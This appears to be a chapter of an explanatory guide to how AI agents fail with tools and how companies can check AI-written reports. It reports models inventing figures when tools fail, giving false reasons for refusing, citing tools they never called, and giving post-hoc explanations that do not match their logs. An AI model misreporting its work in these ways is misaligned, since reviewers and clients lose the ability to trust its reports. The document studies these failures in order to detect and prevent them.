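*ToolFailBench* (Soni, July 2026) tests where tool use fails, using 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needed a tool, and the tool returned a value that contradicted what the model had probably memorised. For example, a share-price tool might return $247.83 when the training text suggests about $180. The other 250 were general-knowledge questions that needed no tool. A program and two language models labelled each response by majority vote.

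The table shows results for seven of the 19 models, as shares of the tasks that needed a tool.

| Model | Used the tool cleanly | Made no valid call | Ignored the result | Added invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
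| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.8% | 17.5% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% |

Grok 4.3 did best, at 86.33%. Skipping the tool call was the most common fault in every model except Llama 3.1 8B, which more often made the call and then ignored the result. Most of these models now have successors, so the pattern is more useful than the exact rates.

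Making a model call tools more often doesn't necessarily help. Llama 3.1 70B called a tool for 78% of the questions that didn't need one but failed to make 24% of the calls it needed.

A skipped call can lead to an invented figure, but not always, because the label also covers refusals to answer. Soni tested two more models, GLM-4 9B and Mistral 7B, which made no valid calls on these tasks. For Mistral, this may be partly due to the software that reads the model's calls. Some of the two models' answers still gave a plausible value after the word "Per" and the name of a tool. An auditor who saw only such an answer would assume that the figure came from the tool, though the log would show that no call took place.

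### Invalid calls and invented tools

A schema check can confirm that a call has the right form, but not that the file or column it names exists. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) examined 4,398 coding-agent runs and found that 9,595 of 120,801 calls, or about 8%, rested on a false assumption about the agent's environment. Most involved missing files, or missing modules and names in Python code. One call tried to import "env" from a module that contained only "Env".

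These errors are usually more of a nuisance than a threat to accuracy, because the computer returns an error message. Agents that recovered typically needed three extra steps. But in 30% of the cases the researchers traced, the agent never retried the call. A model that gives up on a lookup may supply the missing information from memory.

Shan and colleagues also built a program that checks each call against the actual files before it runs. It uses no language model and takes about a thousandth of a second. On 2,508 labelled calls, 94% of its warnings were correct and, judging by its combined score, it caught about 72% of the invalid calls. Agents that received a warning corrected the call at least 95% of the time. A similar check could compare the tables and columns in a query with those in the company's database.

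An error message can't help if the model invents both the tool and its output. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether models do this by giving them requests they could not fulfil. In one version the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. An honest response would state that the right tool was missing.

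Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason, using reinforcement learning on tool tasks, made it invent or misuse tools much more often. The table shows the rates before and after training.

| Training | No tools available | Only an irrelevant tool available |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Training to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Training to write out its reasoning, then call tools | 90.2% | 100.0% |

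Training on school mathematics problems, which involved no tools, also raised the rates. Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is most closely associated with the reasoning step. That is plausible, but the model that reasoned also learned the training task much better. Its score rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the model that called tools directly reached 0.28, so some of the difference in rates may come from how much each model learned.

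The effect was also much smaller in newer models. When the researchers switched on the reasoning mode of Qwen3-32B, its rate with no tools rose from 5.1% to 8.8%. The requests in this version named the missing tool, which may have encouraged the models to act as if they had it.

Fixing the problem after training was difficult. Instructing the model not to use tools that the developer hadn't provided reduced the rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and invented responses reduced it to 55.8%, but the model's score on the tool tasks fell by about a quarter.

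### When a tool returns nothing usable

A valid call to a real tool can still produce nothing that answers the question. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, released in September, studied what a model says next. They invented 16 internal company systems, forced the model to make the right call, and always returned an unusable result. One request for an account balance received this:

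```
{"status":"ok","data":{"value":#Zx!!}}
```

The researchers sorted the responses into four kinds:

- an honest report, which says that the service returned an unreadable value
- an unfaithful refusal, which gives a false reason, such as that the model has no access to account balances
- a hedged answer, which passes on "#Zx!!" with a warning that it may be corrupted
- a fabrication, which gives an invented balance such as $4,182.30, or presents "#Zx!!" as the balance without a warning

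They call fabrications and unfaithful refusals dishonest. The main results cover 688 requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, which was instructed to base its answers on the value from the tool.

| What the tool returned | Declared status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| A server error | Error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | Error | 0.0% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | OK | 45.3% |
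| Unreadable text in place of the value | OK | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | OK | 18.6% |
| A response without the necessary field | OK | 14.0% |
| An empty result | OK | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |

The model never gave a dishonest answer when the tool returned an error. When the tool indicated success but omitted the value, the rate of dishonest answers was 14.10% overall and varied with what the tool returned in place of the value.

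The 45.3% figure probably overstates the danger, because it counts a response that gives the balance as "[REDACTED]" as a fabrication. Few readers would mistake that for a real balance, while almost all would believe a specific amount such as $4,182.30. The labels may also contain errors, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from the same family, assigned them and one person checked a sample of 30. But the gap between declared and undeclared failures is probably too large for labelling errors to explain.

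### Ignored results and added details

In Soni's test, models ignored good tool results most often in finance. Leaving out the two Llama models, the median rate was 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity. Models may have memorised share prices and market values strongly enough to compete with the tool's figures. They sometimes ignored those figures even though the finance instructions called the tool's value "ground truth" and told them never to replace it with a remembered one. These rates come from the labelling program alone, which can miss a correct answer that is worded differently, so the true rates may be lower.

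A model can also overlook a result because of how the software presents it. Some agent software saves a long tool output to a file that the model has to open. In October, *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a program that simulates water chemistry. The program wrote a report, and agents could also ask it to write chosen values with more digits to a second file.

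When the agents received only a table of contents for the report, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did not open the report in 42–60% of runs. In those runs, they usually read the second file instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped the report in about 10% of runs.

The second file was accurate, but the GPT models often cut off its extra digits instead of rounding. In one case, the report gave a pH of 2.751. GPT-5.1 read 2.75065 in the second file and chose 2.750 from the possible answers. Where cutting off digits led to a wrong option, GPT-5.2 chose that option in 26 of 35 cases and Sonnet in 1 of 35.

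To isolate the effect, Zhang and colleagues kept GPT-5.2's simulations the same and changed only how it received the report. Its accuracy was 9.4 percentage points lower with the table of contents than with the report in its input. GPT-5.4 showed the same behavior but no overall loss of accuracy, so an accuracy score alone would not have revealed the behavior.

A small error could lead to a wrong answer, because the wrong options often differed from the right one only in the last digit. But small errors matter in accounts too. The same truncation would turn the group's calculated margin of 0.379985 into 37.9%, and an auditor would have to find out why it didn't match the 38.0% elsewhere in the file.

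Telling the agents that the report was the authoritative source helped, and they then skipped it in fewer than 2% of runs. When they saw the correct value, they answered correctly about 99% of the time. Putting the whole report in the model's input whenever it fitted also largely solved the problem, but telling the agents to round correctly didn't help.

Invented details were rare in Soni's test, at 0.1–2.4% of tasks, but the instructions called for very short answers, which left little room for additions. A model writing a long report has many more opportunities to add an unsupported comparison or explanation to a genuine figure.

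### Wrong results that look right

Models are much better at detecting an error message than a wrong value. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested six models (versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 with and without extended reasoning) by inserting faults into tasks such as booking travel and managing files. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value, such as a number 20–60% too high or too low. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the tool worked properly, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms that coincided with a fault.

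Agents are especially likely to report wrong results when they receive incomplete data. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on tasks with real files and databases. Agents gave confident wrong answers in 38.3% of runs with partial data, compared with 15.3% when the system denied them permission to read the data. One agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

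This looks inconsistent with Sethi and colleagues' finding that a response cut off before the value caused little trouble, but in their test the cut removed the only value that mattered, so the model had nothing to report. When a sales table is cut in half, the model can still add up the remaining rows and report a believable but incomplete total.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, September 2026) measured how often models repeat a tool's false result. The researchers had 14 models answer questions with a web search, summarise documents with the help of another model, and do arithmetic with a code tool. The models included Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and several versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 4. The researchers altered what the tools returned. For example, search results named the former German chancellor Olaf Scholz as the current one.

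On average, the models repeated the false content in 68.0% of search tasks, 40.1% of summaries and 35.5% of calculations. On questions that a model could answer correctly without a tool, the rates were still 56.4%, 26.8% and 33.5%. All 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II when given the altered results. On a smaller set of search questions, four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) repeated about half of the false answers.

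The search figures probably overstate the problem on the open web. The researchers altered every relevant result, so an agent that searched again found more false evidence. Real searches often return some sources that disagree. A company's own database may be closer to the experiment, since an agent often has no other source for an internal figure.

### Deferring to tools or doubting them

Soni counts a model as correct if it repeats a tool's value that contradicts its memory, while Yang and colleagues count much the same behaviour as a failure. A model that always deferred to its tools would therefore get a perfect score on Soni's test and the worst possible score on Yang and colleagues' test. Within a single task, the model may have no way to distinguish a surprising but correct value from an error.

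Developers who push a model to trust or doubt its tools more should therefore expect drawbacks. In Sethi and colleagues' tests, telling three other models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b) to base their answers on the tool's value raised fabrication by 6–17 percentage points. Yang and colleagues tried instructions that encouraged doubt. One told six models to compare each result with their own knowledge, and another told them to check conflicting results with further tool calls.

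| Task | Instruction | Correct with good results | Repeated false results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | None | 94.2% | 75.4% |
| Web search | Compare with own knowledge | 90.9% | 67.6% |
| Web search | Check with more tool calls | 94.2% | 70.0% |
| Summaries | None | 68.1% | 39.0% |
| Summaries | Compare with own knowledge | 63.7% | 29.3% |
| Summaries | Check with more tool calls | 69.9% | 35.2% |
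| Calculations | None | 99.8% | 40.2% |
| Calculations | Compare with own knowledge | 100.0% | 31.2% |
| Calculations | Check with more tool calls | 99.9% | 30.4% |

When the models compared tool results with their own knowledge, they rejected more false results but became less accurate on searches and summaries when the tools were right. Extra checks prevented this drop in accuracy, but the models still repeated 70% of the false search results.

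How much weight to give a tool's result over the model's memory depends on the fact. The tool's result should generally take precedence for a share price or this year's headcount, because the model's memory is probably out of date. A conflict over the first animal in orbit is a better reason to suspect the tool. In either case, the model can flag the conflict, as it can when a document contradicts its memory.

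Models rarely warn readers about a false tool result unprompted. When they repeated a false search result or calculation, only 4.2% of their answers included a warning, although some models had apparently spotted the conflict. When Qwen3-30B repeated a false calculation, its written reasoning mentioned a conflict 87.9% of the time and the correct value 73.0% of the time. A reviewer might therefore find a warning in the model's reasoning that is missing from the report.

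Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning helps with wrong results. Kraishan found that the reasoning versions of models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary versions. But when Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning, confident wrong answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Yang and colleagues also found that reasoning reduced how often two Qwen3 models repeated plausible false results. Without testing, a company can't assume that a reasoning model is either safer or less safe with its tools.

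### What a designer can do

The simplest improvement is to return an explicit error whenever a tool fails. Software between the tool and the model can check for redacted values, missing fields and empty results, and return the error when it finds them. Kaynar and colleagues tested a similar change by replacing partial data with a message that the data was unavailable. Fabrication fell from 35.2% to 16.0%, but not to zero as it had for explicit errors with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so other checks are still needed.

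For partial data, the software could return both the number of rows retrieved and the number expected. A result marked "500 of 1,000 rows" gives the model a clear reason to stop, and a program can block it entirely. An empty result may be correct, as when a query for unpaid invoices finds none, so the tool should distinguish a successful search with no matches from a failed search.

The model should also have to state whether it obtained a usable value. Sethi and colleagues required it to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer, and listed what counts as a failure. Dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Of the 688 responses, 92 improved and one got worse. Telling the model to check the value, without requiring a status line, reduced the rate to only 6.54%. The model seems to have needed an acceptable alternative to answering as well as a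 reminder to check.

Developers often leave this alternative out. The researchers examined the standard instructions in nine frameworks for building agents, and none specified what the model should do when a tool fails. With the instructions from CrewAI, one of the nine, 24.67% of responses were dishonest. In a separate comparison on half of the invented systems, adding the status line to CrewAI's instructions reduced the rate from 28.29% to 6.09%.

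A program can read the status line and block any answer marked as failed. It should also block answers that lack the line, since nearly half of these contained fabrications. But every tool result in the experiment was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have had a perfect score. Before relying on the method, a company should test it on good results too and count how many the model rejects.

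The status line also depends on the model detecting the problem. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report when data was unavailable and never invent a value. The instruction helped when the tool returned an error, but when it returned partial data, the rate of confident wrong answers went from 38% to 40%.

Another safeguard compares the figures in an answer with those in the log. Kaynar and colleagues used code that rejected an answer if none of its main figures appeared in any tool result, and recalculated sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent had received. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also advised the agent after errors and checked that it had answered the right question. Together these measures reduced confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. Code was better at comparing figures than a language model. An earlier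 version used a model to judge whether answers were invented, and it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

The comparison should be stricter for an audit, because an answer with one genuine figure and one invented figure would pass that test. Each figure should match a value in the log or the result of a logged calculation, with the same unit and period. The program also needs a rounding rule so that it accepts 38.0% for 0.379985 and flags 37.9%.

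Checking figures against the log can't reveal that the logged data is incomplete. With partial data, the full set of measures only reduced confident wrong answers from 38.3% to 32.1%, because if the agent receives half the rows, their total still matches the log. Accountants have long used control totals to catch this kind of error. If the group's general ledger shows revenue of £812.4 million but the query's rows add up to £406.2 million, a program can stop the calculation before the model writes anything.

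## Checking the finished report

A control total can stop a bad calculation, but the model may still misdescribe good data when it writes. The last check therefore starts from the finished text and works back to the evidence.

### Splitting the text into claims

One sentence can contain several claims, and only some of them may be wrong. Suppose a draft about the Leeds company reads: "The company has a £4.2 million bank loan at a fixed rate, repayable in 2029." A claim-by-claim checker works in four steps:

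1. It splits the sentence into claims that a reader could check separately.
2. It searches the source documents for evidence on each claim.
3. It decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.
4. It combines the verdicts into a result for the whole report.

| Claim | Evidence found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The company has a £4.2 million bank loan | A loan agreement for £4.2 million | Supported |
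| The loan has a fixed rate | An extract from the agreement that doesn't mention the rate | Open |
| The company must repay the loan in 2029 | A clause that sets repayment in 2027 | Contradicted |

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can change its meaning. Each claim has to make sense alone, so "repayable in 2029" becomes "the loan is repayable in 2029". The checker also has to keep every qualification. If "injuries among employees fell by 20%" becomes "injuries fell by 20%", the checker will test a claim that isn't in the report.

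Contradicted and open claims need different responses. Someone has to correct the repayment date, but the claim that the rate is fixed may well be true, and a reviewer could check it by reading the rest of the agreement. Many checkers obscure this difference by calling both claims "unsupported". The reviewer also needs a list of the claims that failed, because a combined score of one in three doesn't identify them.

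In November, *ProvenanceTrace* (Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) described a checker of this kind for companies. It retrieves the five passages that best match each claim and has a language model judge whether they support it. It checks claims with figures more strictly, comparing the value, unit and scale. In a test on investment questions, the checker found no support for 12.6% of 23,093 claims, or three to four claims per answer. On general-knowledge questions, where it checked claims against Wikipedia, it found no support for 30.4%.

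These rates don't separate invented claims from claims whose evidence the search missed. The five passages included supporting evidence 91.3% of the time in the investment test and 72.7% in the Wikipedia test, so weaker searching probably explains part of the difference. All three researchers work for Domyn, whose model produced the verdicts, and they did not compare those verdicts with human judgments.

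### Classifiers, judges and internal signals

Developers train an entailment classifier, usually a fairly small model, to decide whether one text follows from another. It reads the source and the claim together and outputs a score. The developer sets the score below which a claim fails. *Provenance* (Sankararaman, Yasin and colleagues, 2024) uses compact open models of this kind because they are fast and cheap. Its method can also trace an error to a particular passage.

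An LLM judge is a general language model given the source, the text and grading instructions. It costs more to run, but it can follow detailed rules and give a written reason for each verdict. In *Evaluating Faithfulness in Agentic RAG Systems for e-Governance Applications*, Papageorgiou, Sarlis and colleagues (2025) used three such judges to grade each statement in answers about European Commission press material. They also tracked which search tool supplied each part of an answer, which can help a developer find the source of errors.

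Another kind of detector reads the internal activity of the model that writes the answer. Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, recorded values from the middle-to-late layers of open models and averaged them over the most important tokens in the answer. This gives one list of numbers, a. The software turns the retrieved passages into a second list, d, and measures how far apart the two are:

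D = √[(a − d)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − d)]

Here Σ describes how much the differences usually vary, separately and together. In the simplest case, the formula divides each difference by its usual variation. A difference of 2 counts as 0.5 if the usual variation is 4, and as 4 if it is 0.5. The detector flags the answer if D is above a threshold that the researchers set using 200 labelled examples.

On medical questions answered by Llama 3 8B, LatentAudit told bad answers from good ones almost as well as a GPT-4o judge, scoring 0.942 against the judge's 0.948. The score is the chance that a checker rates a random bad answer as riskier than a random good one, so guessing would score 0.5. LatentAudit took less than a thousandth of a second per answer, while the judge took about five seconds.

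These results may not carry over to ordinary hallucinations, because Yu and colleagues created the test errors artificially by swapping the retrieved passages for contradictory ones. A real model more often has the right page but adds a detail that isn't on it. The researchers also ran a harder test that included answers with only weak or incomplete evidence. On HotpotQA questions with Llama 2, the detector scored 0.99 at separating good answers from contradicted ones, but 0.82 at separating them from partly supported ones.

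LatentAudit would also be difficult for an auditor to use because it works only with open models and gives one score for the whole answer, so the reviewer doesn't learn which claim is at fault or why.

### How accurate the checkers are

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared classifiers and judges on four sets of summaries that people had labelled. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad summaries that a checker catches and the share of good ones that it passes. A checker that flags everything, or nothing, scores 50%.

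| Checker | Type | Judging the whole summary | Judging claim by claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open (110 million parameters) | Classifier | 65.8% | 67.1% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (7 billion) | Classifier | 73.5% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Judge | 58.6% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Judge | 74.4% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 76.6% | 73.0% |
| o3-mini | Judge | 75.0% | 72.1% |

Splitting the summaries into claims helped the smallest judge a good deal but slightly hurt the larger ones. False alarms may be part of the reason. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of good claims, and one flag is enough to fail a summary, it will fail about 40% of good summaries that contain ten claims (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The judges also had different instructions in the two columns, so splitting may not account for the whole difference. Even when it is slightly less accurate, a claim-by-claim check shows the reviewer where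 to look.

FaithBench is the hardest of the four sets. It has ten summaries of each of 75 articles, and its creators chose articles with summaries that earlier checkers had disagreed about. The best checker in the comparison scored only 68.8% on it.

Tamber and colleagues raised this to 84.0% with a method called FaithJudge. Before the judge grades a summary, FaithJudge gives it the other nine summaries of the same article, with human notes on their errors. With o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge caught 322 of 396 summaries with clear errors (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 good ones (13%). The method suits a leaderboard, where many models summarise the same articles. It would help little with a company's new report, because there would be no other versions with marked errors to give the judge.

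People had labelled another 84 summaries "benign", meaning that the summaries added information that was true but not in the article, like the Leeds company's founding year. FaithJudge passed 50 of these 84, although an auditor would object to the additions.

Adding more judges helped little. A majority vote of three models scored 80.7%, slightly above the best of the three (79.5%) but below o3-mini alone (84.0%). This suggests that the judges often make the same mistakes. Some of the remaining disagreement may also come from the labels, since the people who wrote them did not always agree and Tamber's team found errors in their work.

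### Reading the leaderboards

Vectara, which sells software for detecting hallucinations, ranks models by how often they add unsupported information to summaries. Its current leaderboard uses more than 7,700 articles in fields such as law, medicine and finance. A commercial version of the HHEM classifier gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

When Vectara launched this version, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a larger model that Google had recently released, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. These models now have successors, and the measured rates depend on how well the classifier works. Tamber and colleagues compared rankings of ten models and found that Vectara's earlier HHEM leaderboard put 16 of the 45 possible pairs in the opposite order to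 human annotators, while FaithJudge reversed six.

In Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark, models must write long answers based only on a document of up to 32,000 tokens. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) reported a best score of 74.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%. GPT-5 scored 69.6% and the newer GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, so a newer model isn't necessarily more faithful to its sources.

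The best model's 26% failure rate in FACTS isn't directly comparable with Vectara's 3.3%, because the two benchmarks set different tasks and use different judges. FACTS also requires the whole answer to be grounded in the document, so a model can fail often even with a low error rate per claim, as GPT-5 did in its long answers about the GDPR.

Cheng and colleagues also compared an LLM judge with people on a related benchmark of questions about images. The judge caught 78% of the contradictions people had found, and 63% of its flags were correct. It treated trivial and serious errors alike. When one model described a mural almost perfectly but called the artist's signature white instead of black, the judge recorded a contradiction.

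### From error rates to a whole report

Suppose a set of reports contains 1,000 claims, of which 40 are unsupported. A checker catches 90% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of the supported ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Supported claims | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 84 | 916 | 1,000 |

The checker is useful here because it reduces the error rate from 4% among all claims to about 0.4% among those it passes. But 48 of its 84 flags are false alarms, so a reviewer will find a real problem in only 43% of the flagged claims. A leaderboard that counted flags as errors would show an error rate of 8.4%, more than double the true rate.

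False alarms become a bigger problem as unsupported claims become rarer. If only 4 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, the same checker would catch three or four of them and raise about 50 false alarms. Only about 7% of its flags would be correct, and a busy reviewer might well stop taking them seriously.

If each claim independently has a 1% chance of error, a report with 100 claims will be free of error only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). For 95% of such reports to be free of error, the error rate per claim would have to be about 1 in 2,000.

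At the original error rate of 4%, fewer than 2% of 100-claim reports would be free of error. If reviewers corrected all 36 unsupported claims that the checker in the example flagged, this would rise to about 67%.

In practice, errors are often connected, as missed passages in a search are. If a model uses last year's accounts by mistake, it may get twenty figures wrong in one report and none in the next. More reports will be free of error, but the rest will contain many more errors. Connected errors can also be easier to find, since one wrong figure should prompt the reviewer to check everything else from the same source.

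### Checkers that read other agents' conclusions

These calculations assume that the checker compares each claim with its source. In a system with several agents, the checker may instead read the other agents' conclusions. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, September 2026) tested this case with a simulated supply chain.

Six agents each handled one step, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop, and each filed a report. Arslan planted a fault at one of the first five steps, such as a quantity that contradicted earlier records. Another model, acting as auditor, had to name the step where the fault began. If an agent had raised an alarm, its report included a line naming the suspected step.

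The clearest results come from runs with GPT-4.1 mini as the agents and Qwen3-30B as the auditor. In 59.5% of cases, no agent had named the true origin of the fault. In those cases, the auditor found the origin 4.1% of the time from the agents' reports, compared with 60.3% from the raw documents. With the reports, it did worse than the 20% expected from picking one of the five steps at random, because it nearly always chose a step that one of the agents had suggested.

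In 7,996 runs with no fault and no alarm, the auditor never accused anyone. But when an agent raised a false alarm in a run with no fault, the auditor blamed an innocent party 34.4% of the time with GPT-4.1 mini's reports and 62.6% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5's. The auditor's agreement with an agent is therefore weak evidence that the agent was right.

Arslan then removed the line with the suspected step and left the rest of each report unchanged.

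| Agents' suggestions | Correct with the line | Correct without the line | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True origin not among them | 4.1% | 45.2% | +41.2 points |
| True origin among them | 70.5% | 55.7% | −14.7 points |

The changes come from unrounded figures. Removing the line helps when the agents are wrong, but it also takes away a useful clue when they are right. If the agents are wrong in a share p of cases, the average change in percentage points is:

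41.2p − 14.7(1 − p) = 55.9p − 14.7

This is zero when p = 14.7 / 55.9, or about 0.26. Removing the line therefore improves accuracy on average if the agents are wrong more than about 26% of the time, and reduces it if they are wrong less often.

Claude Haiku 4.5's results fit this reasoning well. On its reports, removing the line gained 26.7 points when the agents were wrong and lost 9.0 when they were right, so the break-even point is 25%. Haiku's agents were wrong in 27% of cases, and the auditor's overall accuracy barely changed, from 63.2% to 63.5%. With GPT-4.1 mini, overall accuracy rose from 26.0% to 35.5%. The formula predicts a rise of about 19 points, so these overall figures must cover a somewhat different set of cases.

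A company can't assume that 26% is the right threshold for its own system. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as auditors, the gains ranged from 8.5 to 39.0 points and the losses from 1.5 to 30.0. In a second simulation, about software suppliers, Arslan found large gains and no clear loss. Both settings were artificial, and finding where a fault began is a different task from checking a sentence against a page. Arslan had set out to test another hypothesis, which failed, but the later replications followed plans fixed in advance.

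The safest design is probably to keep the agents' conclusions but show them to the checker later. The checker first gets the claim and the original documents, without notes such as "verified against the loan agreement", and records its own verdict. The system can then show it the notes and send any disagreement to a person. Developers should also be careful about what counts as a source. In the investment test by Saxena and colleagues, the evidence included the agents' own logs, so an earlier agent's mistake could count as support for the final claim.

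### What a human reviewer needs to do

A named person has to answer for the finished report, but people can be as easily led as Arslan's auditor. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without looking for evidence against it. Psychologists have long studied it in pilots and doctors, who get little practice at catching their equipment's mistakes because it is usually right. A reviewer who has just approved 200 correct sentences in a row has had similarly little practice at catching errors.

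Reading a report is a poor way to find unsupported claims because language models write false sentences as fluently as true ones. If a report says the Leeds company's loan is "repayable in 2029", the date looks plausible, but so would 2027, and a reviewer can only tell which is right by opening the loan agreement. Somebody at Deloitte presumably read its report for the Australian government before it went out, but the invented book was still in the version the client received.

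A company can make it harder for reviewers to approve claims without opening the source. For each claim, it could require them to enter the relevant detail and its location in the source, such as "2027, clause 6", before they see the checker's verdict. This takes longer than ticking an "approved" box, but it leaves evidence of the review, while a ticked box shows only that someone clicked it.

The main obstacle is time. The table is based on the 1,000 claims from the earlier example and an assumed five minutes per claim for a reviewer to open the source and check it.

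| What the reviewer checks | Claims | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim | 1,000 | 83 hours |
| Flagged claims only | 84 | 7 hours |
| Flagged claims, the 50 most important others and a random sample of 60 | 194 | 16 hours |

Checking only the flagged claims takes little work, but it leaves in place the four errors that the checker missed. If the reviewer also checks a random sample of 60 of the 916 claims that passed, the chance of finding at least one of the four is only about 24%. To raise this to 95%, the reviewer would have to check more than half of the 916.

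The random sample is still worth taking because it measures the error rate among claims that passed. If the reviewer finds no errors in 60 random claims, the true rate is probably below 5%. With 300 clean claims, it is probably below 1%. These limits hold with 95% confidence, provided the reviewer doesn't overlook any errors in the sample.

The 50 important claims should be the most material ones, such as any statement about the conditions of the Leeds company's loan, even if the checker has passed them all. Claims that combine several sources or rest on a new query also deserve attention, since earlier experiments found more errors in such claims. Results from these 50 claims can't be projected onto the rest, so the reviewer should record them separately from the random sample's results.

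People may disagree about which errors matter. In a small check of 20 of Arslan's planted faults, a human rater found the stated fact clear every time, but in half the cases, all of them missing records, the fault's importance was arguable. When a claim could change a reader's decision, it therefore makes sense for a second person to review any doubtful omission and for both people to write down their reasons.

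A company can measure how well its reviewers work by planting errors in a test copy of a report. If a reviewer finds 15 of 20, the catch rate is about 75%, though a test this small gives only a rough estimate. In the earlier example, the checker flagged 36 of the 40 unsupported claims. At a 75% catch rate, the reviewer would confirm 27 of those, leaving 13 errors in the published text instead of only the four the checker missed. The planted errors should be as subtle as real ones, such as a wrong repayment date or a missing subsidiary, because a reviewer who spots an absurd figure may still miss a plausible one.

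## Recording provenance so that others can repeat the work

A claim's provenance is its recorded history, from its sources to the finished sentence. A reviewer can check a repayment date only if the company still has the version of the loan agreement that the AI system read.

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to write a report on a small US company that wants a loan. The report, dated 10 April 2026, includes the sentence "Operating expenses rose 12.5% to $4.5 million." The system found the 2024 figure, $4.0 million, in the company's 2024 annual report, and the 2025 figure in its 2025 annual report. It then used a calculator to compute (4.5 − 4.0) / 4.0 = 12.5%.

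### What to record for each claim

| Record | In the example |
|---|---|
| Documents | Complete copies of both annual reports, with their versions, publication dates, download dates and hashes (digital fingerprints) |
| Passage location | 2024 report, page 41, row "Operating expenses", column "2024", in $ millions |
| Search | The query, any filters, the version of the index and all the passages it returned |
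| Tool call | The inputs 4.5 and 4.0, the result 0.125, the start and end times, and any errors |
| Code | The formula and the version of the software that ran it |
| Model | The exact version, instructions, settings, full input and full output |
| Edits and approvals | An analyst changed "increased" to "rose", and a named credit officer approved the page on 10 April |

The bank should keep whole documents, because the text that disproves a claim may be on a different page from the passage the system used. It should also keep search results the system didn't use, since they may contradict the claim.

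Software can record most of this provenance automatically. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes two such systems for checking mathematics and statistics. Before each tool call, the software saves and hashes the code and records the time. Afterwards, it records the time again and saves the complete output. It also keeps the records of failed calls.

### Why the model's explanation is not a record

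Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can ask for an explanation afterwards. Neither text is a reliable record of the work, because neither is guaranteed to describe the computation behind the answer. In *From Output Quality to Auditability*, Qian and Ge (2026) caution that a generated rationale may not reflect the process that produced the answer. Earlier experiments found the same problem in models whose answers did not change when researchers altered their written reasoning.

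An explanation the model generates afterwards is even weaker evidence. If the analyst asks why the system used $4.0 million, the model may generate a plausible answer, such as that it searched for a newer figure and found none, when the log contains no such search.

The written reasoning is still worth keeping because it sometimes mentions a conflict that the final answer omits. The bank should label it as the model's own text and keep it separate from what other software logged. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what AI agents do, treats how a record was produced as one of the record's basic properties.

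### Linking the records

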